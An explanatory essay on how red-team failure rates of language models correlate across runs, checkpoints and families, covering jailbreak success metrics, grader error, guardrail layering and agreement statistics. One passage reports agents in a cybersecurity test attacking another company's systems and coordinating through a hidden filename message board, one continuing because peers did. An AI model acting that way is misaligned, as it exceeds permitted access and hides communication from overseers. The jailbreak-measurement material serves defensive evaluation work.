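# Correlated failures within an AI model family, and what red-teaming one family can show

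## What does a red-team number measure, and what is being generalised from it?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find inputs that make it misbehave. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write a response to whatever a user types (the prompt). Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the refusal. Red teams once reported mainly examples of failures. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they now often also report a percentage, the attack success rate, which people use to argue that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

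That percentage often comes from testing one model many times, and the tests are not independent. A model that fails on a prompt today will probably fail on it tomorrow, and a sibling from the same developer may fail on it too. Failures are correlated when two runs, models or safeguards fail on the same prompts more often than their separate failure rates predict. How much the correlation matters depends on what a reader wants to conclude from the percentage.

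A language model is a large set of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage, in which the model learns patterns from data, from post-training, which refines its behaviour. A red team tests a checkpoint, which is one fixed set of weights. Several checkpoints can descend from one pretraining run. A model family, such as Llama or Claude, is the group of models that one developer releases under a shared name. These models usually share data and methods, but they do not always share a pretraining run.

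Developers also put guardrails around a model, which are components meant to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions, such as a classifier that reads the user's message, a rule filter, or a probe that monitors the model's internal states. The model inside is called the protected model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, scores them on security (how well they stop attacks), efficiency (what resources they need to run) and utility (how little they interfere with ordinary use). Attack success rate is relevant only to security.

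### Tries, prompts and graders

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because most studies count goals rather than attacks. A goal is one harmful request, such as a request for help making a phishing website. If a red team makes fifty attempts at a goal and one works, many studies record the goal as met. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts, each with probability p of succeeding, as 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, that chance is about 60% for ninety attempts and 98% for 392.

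Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 chat model, while an older attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, succeeded on 31%. But for their own attack they drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and kept the one that a scoring program rated most harmful. For the older attack they drew only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The two percentages estimate different quantities, so we can't conclude from them which attack is stronger without further assumptions.

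They then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 responses per request at every temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word). The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from practically zero to a small chance, which adds up over 49 draws. So two models with the same average rate can differ widely in how many requests will eventually break them. The average doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts, and most questions about correlated failure depend on that.

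Simply repeating a request is a strong attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, most with about fifty tries per request, and the best reached an 88% success rate on a Llama 2 model. Asking each request once without a jailbreak gave a baseline of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same 160 requests fifty times each, at high temperature and without a jailbreak, and got 83%. They used a different grader, so the comparison is rough, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from the number of tries.

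The choice of prompts can make a rate just as misleading. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers them has not failed. In the category of political activities, where Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts and found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable. The rate also depends on how the attacker sets up the attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that a defender should care about every prompt on which some variant of an attack succeeds, and that the rate for the single best variant leaves some of those prompts out.

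Then there is the grader, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Graders err in both directions. If α is the true success rate, the rate a study should expect to report is

reported rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail exactly half the time and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. If the grader catches 76% of real failures on system A and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses, A's reported failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% on system B and wrongly flags 30%, B's is 60%. The gap comes entirely from the grader's errors. They cite a similar problem in practice, from an attack study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. A rule-based grader put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader put it at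 64% and 36%, which reverses the order.

That example matters for comparisons between families, because a grader that misreads one family's style of refusal creates a false difference between them. If the grader makes the same mistake on every family, the families appear to share failures that never happened.

### Prompts in rows, systems in columns

Suppose a red team fixes the number of tries, the prompts and the grader. Each test then either passes or fails, and the results fit in a table with one row per prompt and one column per system. The entries below are invented. A1 and A2 are checkpoints from one pretraining run, A3 is from the same family but a different pretraining run, and B and C are from two other families.

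| Prompt | A1 | A2 | A3 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 2 | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 3 | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 6 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 7 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 8 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 9 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
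| 10 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Failure rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 10% |

Each column gives one system's failure rate. Each row gives an idea of a prompt's difficulty, meaning how readily it makes systems in general fail. Comparing two columns gives their joint failure rate. A1 and A2 fail together on 30% of prompts, whereas two unrelated systems with the same failure rates would fail together on about 9%. All five systems fail on prompt 1, so the all-fail rate, written β, is 10%, whereas multiplying the five separate failure rates would predict about 0.14%. The bottom row of the table doesn't show either gap.

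A tester can repeat the exercise at five levels:

1. Same prompt again. The tester fills the same cell a second time. Models choose their words partly at random, so the result can change, and the share of failures over many runs estimates the per-prompt failure probability, θ(x). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise.
2. New prompts. The tester adds rows. Wang calls the variation from drawing one set of questions instead of another data noise, and no amount of re-asking the old questions reduces it.
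3. New checkpoint from the same pretraining run. The developer repeats only the post-training, and the tester adds a column.
4. New pretraining run. The developer starts again from different random weights, even if the data and the method stay the same.
5. New family. Another developer, with other data and other methods, supplies the column.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of post-training, pretraining run and data. They point out that jailbreak benchmarks test a single checkpoint, then treat the list of jailbreaks that work on it as a property of the data and safety training behind it. In the terms of the table, such a benchmark has only one column, however many rows it has.

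Repeating a test on the same prompt and model does not replace testing other prompts or models. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes this point about language models that mark language learners' writing, using a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores by source. Agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model supports a conclusion only about that prompt and that model. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, so a thousand reruns of column A1 give a very precise estimate for A1 but add no information about B.

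### Three claims behind one percentage

If a red-team report gives a failure rate of 3%, the narrowest claim it can support is that the tested checkpoint failed at that rate on those prompts, with the stated number of attempts and grader. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a test's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. An estimate for the wider population needs a wider error bar, because a different sample of questions would have given a different rate. It also requires the tested prompts to resemble that population, and a list of jailbreaks from last year's papers may not.

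A broader claim is that the whole family is as safe as the red-team number suggests. To support it, the tester needs results from several members of the family to estimate how much they differ. Kishore distinguishes fixed from random models. Models are fixed when a report concerns only the models it lists, so the differences between them are part of what it describes. When the listed models stand in for others, they are random, and the error bar has to widen to include their differences as a source of error. The size of those differences can't be estimated from one model. Kishore asks authors to state which of the two claims they are making, and red-team reports would be easier to read if they did the same.

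The broadest claim is that a guardrail works with any model. The measured failure rate combines two defences, because a harmful response gets out only when the guardrail misses the attack and the protected model then complies. Suppose a guardrail misses 20 attacks in 100, and the model behind it refuses 19 of those 20. The combined system fails on 1% of attacks. With the same guardrail and a model that refuses only 8 of the 20, it fails on 12%. *ChannelGuard* (2026), which describes filters for applications built from several language models, uses the term "borrowed safety" for outcomes that are safe because the model behaved well when the filter did not fire. The guardrail's own miss rate may also change with the model. An output filter checks the protected model's writing, which varies from model to model. A probe on internal states has to be fitted to each new model before it can work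 there.

### What "understates the problem" can mean

Critics of single-family testing sometimes argue that its figures understate the problem. This could mean that they understate the uncertainty of the measured rate, the chance that two systems fail together, or the failure rate of a family that nobody tested. These are separate claims. To assess each one, we have to ask what we can infer from one family's results on known prompts, with a known number of tries and a known grader.

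Ignoring correlation between test results can make the error bar too narrow. If 100 prompts are run ten times each and 10% of the runs fail, treating the results as 1,000 independent tests gives a standard error of just under one percentage point. But if every prompt gives the same result all ten times, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent tests that would give the same precision, is only 100, and the standard error is three points. The correlation does not bias the 10% estimate in either direction.

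Correlation can also make simultaneous failures more common than the individual failure rates suggest. Suppose a company runs two guardrails in sequence, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through both, but if both guardrails miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second guardrail adds no protection. In that case, if the company assumed the misses were unrelated, it would underestimate the share of attacks that get through by a factor of ten, even though both individual rates were accurate.

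It can also mean that another family fails more often than the tested one. Most people probably read it this way, but another family may also fail less often. In the table above, a red team that tested only A1 would report 30%, which is too low for B and too high for C. A model trained against well-known jailbreaks will have a low failure rate on them, and a competitor's model without that training may do much worse. But if a red team spends weeks adapting its attacks to one model, its prompts will suit that model's weaknesses and may work less well on others. A low rate for C on prompts tuned to A is still weak evidence that C is safe, since an attacker targeting C would tune the prompts to C.

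## Why do repeated runs of one model fail on the same prompts?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The picks differ from run to run, but the probabilities depend only on the text so far and the model's weights, which don't change between runs. Every run on a prompt is therefore a new draw from the same distribution of responses.

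Two runs of one model tend to fail on the same prompts because the probability of failure differs from prompt to prompt but is the same for both runs. This per-prompt failure probability, θ(x), is the probability that the model gives a response to prompt x that the grader would count as a failure. It is close to 0 if the model almost always refuses the prompt and close to 1 if its responses are almost always harmful. It depends on the checkpoint, the temperature and the grader.

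Repeated runs can fail on the same prompts without influencing each other. If we already know θ(x), the model's probability of failing on prompt x, the result of one run tells us nothing more about the next. But if we pick a prompt at random and don't know its θ(x), a failure on the first run raises our estimate of the chance that the second will fail, because it suggests that the prompt is difficult for this model.

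### How often two runs both fail

Suppose a tester picks a prompt at random and runs it twice. If the prompt is x, both runs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The chance over all prompts is the average of that square, E[θ²]. Write μ for the average of θ, which is the model's ordinary failure rate. The variance of a quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

chance that both runs fail = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ).

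Two unrelated runs would both fail with probability μ². Two runs of one model on the same prompt fail together at least that often, because the difference is the variance of θ across prompts, which is never negative. The two probabilities are equal only if every prompt has the same θ.

The result comes from research on ordinary software. Engineers hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, they would make different mistakes, so a system that took a majority vote of the versions would almost never fail. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x, and proved that the versions fail independently only if θ is the same for every input. They compared this to tossing two similar coins under a randomly chosen condition. If each coin lands tails 40% of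 the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, one of which is easy and makes up 99% of use. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Once one program has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same input is μ + Var(θ)/μ, which here is about 64%.

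To apply this to a language model, we treat runs as the programs and the checkpoint as the population of programmers. In some ways the model fits this case better than it fits software. Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody could estimate θ(x) for new software, because that would take many separately written versions. For a language model, a tester can estimate θ(x) by running the same prompt repeatedly. Eckhardt and Lee's result also describes an average over pairs of programs, and a particular pair might never fail on the same input. Two runs of one checkpoint share a single θ(x), so the formula applies directly to that checkpoint.

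Whether runs tend to fail on the same prompts depends on how much θ varies across prompts, not on how high it is. Even when a model rarely fails, its failures can nearly always coincide across runs, and frequent failures can be unrelated.

### Two different systems

For one run each of two systems, A and B, the chance that both fail on prompt x is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over prompts gives

chance that both fail = μA × μB + Cov(θA, θB).

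The covariance is positive if the prompts that are difficult for A also tend to be difficult for B. It can also be negative. Suppose half of the prompts are about hacking and half are about fraud. A fails 20% of the time on each hacking request and never on fraud requests, and B does the reverse. Each model fails 10% of the time overall. Two runs of A both fail 2% of the time, and two unrelated systems with the same overall failure rate would both fail 1% of the time, but A and B never both fail on the same prompt.

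Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, derived this result for programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. They concluded that such programs could, in theory, fail together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in a real application. They report a positive correlation in data from a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, and a negative one in an experiment they describe as rather contrived.

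Even with a positive covariance, the chance that A and B fail together is never higher than the average of the chance that two runs of A both fail and the chance that two runs of B both fail. But if B is much weaker than A, two runs of A can still be safer than one run of each. Only testing can show how large the covariance is for sibling checkpoints or for models from different developers.

Littlewood and Miller also showed that inputs and programs are interchangeable in the mathematics. Suppose a developer's checkpoints differ in their overall failure rates because training partly depends on chance. If a tester picks one checkpoint at random and gives it two different prompts, or a thousand, the results are correlated because they all depend on that checkpoint's overall failure rate.

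### The same failure rate with opposite risks

Two invented models both fail 1% of the time. The uniform model has the same failure probability, θ = 1%, on every prompt. The patchy model fails every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

| | Uniform model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Two runs on a random prompt both fail | 0.01% | 1% |
| Ten runs on a random prompt all fail | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |
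| At least one of 100 runs on a random prompt fails | 63% | 1% |
| At least one of 100 runs fails, each on a new random prompt | 63% | 63% |

If a company runs ten copies of the uniform model on the same task, they will almost never all fail, whereas ten copies of the patchy model will all fail on one task in a hundred. The patchy model holds up better against an attacker who keeps retrying a single forbidden request, because it will refuse 99 out of 100 such requests no matter how often the attacker repeats them, while the uniform model will probably comply within 100 tries.

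Runs are correlated whenever θ varies between prompts. For a given average failure rate, this correlation raises the chance that all of several runs fail and lowers the chance that at least one does. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K gives the chance of at least one failure in K runs of a single prompt if p is that prompt's θ(x). If p is the average over many prompts, the formula overstates how many of them will fail at least once in K runs.

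The last row of the table makes the patchy model less reassuring. An attacker who can change the request, and not just repeat it, will find a failure as quickly in one model as in the other. Once the attacker has found a prompt that breaks the patchy model, that prompt works every time.

Majority voting over several runs has a similar limit. Eckhardt and Lee showed that as the number of voters grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which θ is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. Voting would remove nearly all of the uniform model's failures and none of the patchy model's. They also worked through a milder hypothetical case, in which programs have an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. If these programs failed independently, five voting versions would be enough to push the failure rate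 below one in a billion, but with the varying θ it takes seventeen.

### What repeated sampling has found

Real models fall somewhere between the uniform model and the patchy one, and researchers have begun to measure where by running the same prompts many times. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B (8B means 8 billion weights). Each model received each request twenty times, with five random seeds (numbers that start the random sampling) at each of four temperatures. Another language model then labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

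Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the requests got the same label all twenty times. Larsen presents the result as evidence of instability because the label changed at least once on the other 18% to 28%. The average share of requests whose label changed fell from 25% to 18% when Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, and to 11% when he merged it with refusal. The grader caused some of the remaining changes. On 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text in all five runs at temperature zero, but the grader labelled the copies differently in nine cases.

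Full compliance was even more concentrated, occurring in only 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs. For those 454 pairs, Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two tries to get the first harmful answer. The estimate excludes the other 87% of pairs, in which twenty tries produced no full compliance.

The stability of results varied greatly with the subject of the request. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found unstable results for about 89% of the 112 copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Intermediate values of θ seem to be most common where it is debatable whether the request is harmful at all.

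In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, which are all small or old by now. The test used about 225 prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark that sorts harmful requests by type of risk, and ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. The average failure rate was 14.4%. Of the pairs of a prompt and a model, 82% had no failures in three runs, compared with the 63% or so expected if every prompt were equally difficult. The worst model failed 32% of the time, yet about two-thirds of its prompts had no failures, compared with about one-third expected under equal difficulty. Some of this repetition is unsurprising, since at temperature zero the sampling program always takes the most probable token and the responses hardly vary.

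A larger experiment avoids that problem. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, five times each in a short test and then 150 times each in a separate long test. Qwen's failure rate was 7.50% in the short test and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. Gemma's failure rate was 0.63% in both tests, while the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 to 290.

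If every prompt had the same θ, 150 runs per prompt would have produced at least one failure on practically every prompt for Qwen and on about 61% of them for Gemma. The actual shares were 27% and 5%. These shares give a rough lower bound on the joint failure rate. Qwen's failures all fell on 27% of the prompts, so those prompts failed about 28% of the time on average. Two runs on a random prompt therefore both fail at least 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.57% if the runs were independent. Gemma fails much less often, but its failures are more concentrated, so its lower bound is about twenty times the rate for independent runs.

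Qwen also failed the long test on 764 of the 771 prompts it had failed in the short one. Prompts that had passed the short test were more likely to fail later if their wording or meaning resembled that of prompts that had already failed. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to rank the passing prompts by this resemblance, and the top tenth of its ranking for Qwen contained a quarter of the failures that only the long test revealed. So a prompt's difficulty depends at least partly on what it asks and how it is worded. Grading errors may also explain some of the repeated failures. The grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses, and if it marks the same kind of safe answer as a failure every time, the same prompts will appear to fail repeatedly.

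In the smaller study, Broadwater concluded that a few runs per prompt underestimate the risk. In the larger study, the average failure rate barely changed between five runs and 150, but the short test underestimated how many prompts can fail.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested the same four models on about 90 prompts, running each prompt 100 times at temperature zero and fewer times at higher temperatures. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts than in a three-run test. The broad definition of failure greatly affected the results for GPT-OSS-20B. About 7.8% of its responses at temperature zero counted as failures, but most of these were gibberish, and only 1.3% were harmful.

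Broadwater then predicted the number of incidents by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. For 100,000 queries, this gave 1,262 harmful responses from GPT-OSS-20B and 5,361 from Gemma. The expected total is the same whether or not runs are independent, although Broadwater describes this step as depending on independence. Correlation changes how the incidents cluster. If all 100,000 queries were the same prompt, the uniform model above would produce about 1,000 failures, and the patchy model would produce either none or 100,000. Broadwater does warn that repeated responses from a live service may be correlated for other reasons, such as a temporary server fault, and that this would make the error bars too narrow.

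### Prompts that almost never fail, and prompts that always do

A prompt with no failures in 150 runs may still have a θ above zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each, without jailbreaks. They also recorded one response per question generated by choosing the most probable token at every step.

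| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one response | Questions with a harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Prompts with a θ of exactly zero are therefore rarer than they appear in short tests, and the patchy model is too extreme. But a very small θ matters far more when a prompt is retried many times than when two runs are compared. A prompt with θ = 0.01% has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 runs, but the chance that two given runs both fail on it is one in 100 million.

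With so many runs, rare grading errors also add up. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions, even if every answer were safe. The result for Olmo suggests the error rate was well below that, at least if the grader was equally reliable on every model.

Running each question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, collected its responses, and weighted each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered copy. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

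This made it practical to test 25 harmless-looking rewordings of nearly every question, and the rewordings often changed θ by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. The lowest estimates are hard to check, because 10,000 ordinary runs would probably produce no failures at rates that low. Still, θ(x) clearly depends on the exact wording, so a request that looks safe after thousands of runs may fail often when a user phrases it differently.

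On other prompts, a model fails every time and in the same way. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such prompts among factual questions, not harmful requests. For each wrong answer, they sampled fifteen more answers to the same question at a moderate temperature, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion weights and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. As the models got larger, errors that varied from run to run became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So in these families, a larger share of the larger models' errors repeated on every run.

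Repeated errors weaken the common method of catching mistakes by running a prompt several times and distrusting the answer if the runs disagree. On science questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a detector of this kind rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied between runs, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

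A different model may be a better check. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But Llama is much larger and presumably makes fewer errors overall, so without its error rate on other questions, we can't tell whether 9.6% is more or less than we would expect by chance.

None of these experiments tested a current frontier model, and the safety experiments mostly used plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. The formula for joint failure holds for any model, but the distribution of θ across prompts may be quite different for a large, heavily trained model under attack.

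### Shared surroundings and contact between runs

In all of these experiments, each run received a prompt and returned an answer without access to the other runs. Many models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents can fail together for two reasons besides having the same weights.

One reason repeated runs fail together is that they share an environment. Suppose that on one day in a hundred, a web page contains text that makes an agent misbehave whenever it reads the page. A tester who does one run a day for a year will see a failure rate of about 1%, but a company that starts a thousand runs on a day when the text is there will get a thousand failures. The formula for joint failure still works here only if we treat the prompt and the environment together as the thing that varies. A tester who repeats a prompt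 in one unchanging environment would miss this source of variation.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson calls this environment-agent spread. He gives an AI developer's shared code repository and a popular website as places where it might happen. This is his inference, not a description of an incident. He adds that such failures could have many explanations, which would change how strongly we should expect them to coincide across copies of a model or across different models.

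The other reason is contact, where one run's output becomes part of another run's input. The runs are then not independent, even for a known prompt in a known environment, so squaring θ(x) doesn't give the probability that two runs both fail. Anderson describes a case that OpenAI researchers presented at a security conference in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and used filenames in a shared software store as a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing the same.

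Anderson thinks the bad behaviour spread from agent to agent, but he calls such claims somewhat speculative. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals, and many details are not public. He also thinks an agent would probably have found the message board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. If so, some of these agents would have misbehaved without contact with the others, because they had similar training and similar tasks.

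To separate these causes, a tester can first give each run its own fresh copy of the environment and no way to communicate with the others. Any remaining shared failures come from the weights and the prompt, or from the grader. The tester can then vary the environment while keeping the prompt the same, and finally let the runs communicate and measure how much the joint failure rate changes.

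## How is failure correlation measured?

Two systems that fail often will sometimes fail on the same prompt by chance, so we can't interpret a joint failure rate without knowing what chance alone would produce. Researchers make this comparison in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose a tester gives 1,000 prompts to systems A and B, with one run each, and gets these invented results:

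| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| A passes | 36 | 924 | 960 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

A fails on 4% of the prompts and B on 6%. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on 4% × 6% = 0.24% of the prompts, or 2.4 of the 1,000. They fail together on 24, ten times as many. A company that multiplied the two failure rates to predict the joint rate would be wrong by this ratio. The ratio is a poor way to compare pairs of systems, because its maximum depends on their failure rates. A fails on only 40 prompts, so A and B can fail together on at most 40, which limits their ratio to 16.7. Two systems that each fail half the time can't have a ratio above 2, even if they fail on exactly the same prompts.

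### Correlating the pass/fail labels

The usual measure is φ (phi), which is the ordinary correlation coefficient with each failure labelled 1 and each pass labelled 0. If pA and pB are the two failure rates,

φ = (joint failure rate − pA × pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)).

For A and B, φ is 0.0216 / 0.0465, or about 0.46. A φ of zero means the systems fail together exactly as often as they would by chance.

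*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that the same formula can split the joint failure rate into two parts. Of the 24 joint failures, 2.4 come from the separate failure rates and 21.6 from the correlation. Both parts matter when choosing a second system. Suppose a company could replace B with system C, which fails on 200 prompts, including 30 that A also fails on. The φ for A and C is only 0.28, but they fail together on more prompts than A and B do (30 rather than 24).

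φ can reach 1 only if the two failure rates are equal. Since the joint failure rate of A and B can't exceed 4%, their φ can't exceed 0.81. At the other extreme, if they never failed together, φ would be only −0.05, so at low failure rates φ barely registers that two systems avoid each other's failures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, who studies checks on the actions of AI agents, reports φ divided by its maximum alongside φ itself. For A and B the result is 0.57, because 24 joint failures lie 57% of the way from the 2.4 that chance predicts to the 40 that are possible.

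Many coefficients exist for tables like this one, but Warrens (2008) proved that a family of them becomes Loevinger's H when each is divided by its maximum. H is unstable when one system fails almost always. If a filter misses 990 of 1,000 attacks and A fails on 40 of them, chance predicts 39.6 joint failures and the maximum is 40, so a single prompt can change the result from complete overlap to less overlap than chance.

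### Agreement and accuracy

Cohen's kappa starts from agreement, the share of prompts on which both systems fail or both pass. A and B agree on 94.8% of prompts. But two unrelated systems with the same failure rates would agree on 90.5%, because both nearly always pass. Kappa measures the excess over chance as a share of the excess that is possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

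For A and B it is about 0.45.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that accurate language models always look similar if their raw agreement isn't corrected for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%.

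Kappa equals φ if the two systems fail equally often, and it lies closer to zero if they don't. Suppose one system fails on 1% of prompts, another fails on half, and the second fails wherever the first does. Their failures overlap as much as possible, but φ is only 0.10 and kappa 0.02. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers φ because kappa mixes how often systems fail with how far their failures depend on each other. φ has a milder version of the same problem, since its maximum varies with the systems' failure rates.

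On multiple-choice questions, agreement when both err measures how often two models choose the same wrong option, out of the questions both get wrong. With four options per question, two models that pick among the wrong ones at random will match a third of the time. This measure shows whether models share misconceptions, but not how often both are wrong. It is also of little use for jailbreak tests with pass/fail labels, because every joint failure counts as a match unless the tester compares the responses' content.

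Goel and colleagues combine these ideas in a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It has the same form as kappa but uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers. To get the observed agreement for a question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This gives the chance that both models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. They then average over all questions. The chance agreement is

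q1 × q2 + (1 − q1)(1 − q2) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where q1 and q2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and k is the number of options. If both models give the correct option 80% on average and every question has four options, chance agreement is about 65%. An observed agreement of 75% would then give a CAPA of about 0.28.

Using probabilities keeps small differences from looking large. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ, but their probabilities are almost the same. For plain pass/fail labels, CAPA reduces to kappa, so it is also 0.45 for A and B.

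Even identical models can have a low CAPA. If two models both give 50% to each of two options on every question, their CAPA is zero, because knowing one model's random pick doesn't help predict the other's. Two models can also have a positive CAPA without having anything special in common, because the formula for chance agreement assumes that all questions are equally hard and all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If some questions are hard for all models, almost any two models will agree more than the formula predicts.

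### How many independent layers is a pair worth?

A company that puts several guardrails around a model may want to know how much protection the second one adds. Yang converts the joint failure rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(joint failure rate) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate failure rates. For A and B, g is √(4% × 6%), or about 4.9%, and n is about 1.24. The pair lets through as much as 1.24 unrelated layers would if each missed 4.9% of attacks. If A and B were unrelated, n would be 2.

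The lowest possible n is usually a little above 1. For A and B it is 1.07, the value if B failed on every prompt that A fails on. Yang reports this floor next to n because it rises when the failure rates are far apart. In his data, a simple blocklist missed 86% of dangerous actions, and pairing it with a language model that judged the actions gave floors of 1.83 to 1.88. The distance between complete overlap and independence was too small to interpret in those cases.

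Kohli uses a different count, the Kish effective sample size, which comes from survey statistics. For k systems with an average φ of φ̄, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄).

The effective number of systems is the number of independent systems whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones. For A and B it is about 1.37. It describes the precision of an average, so it suits panels of graders that vote. Kohli's nine graders had an average φ of 0.39 and were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. It doesn't measure how often all the systems fail at once.

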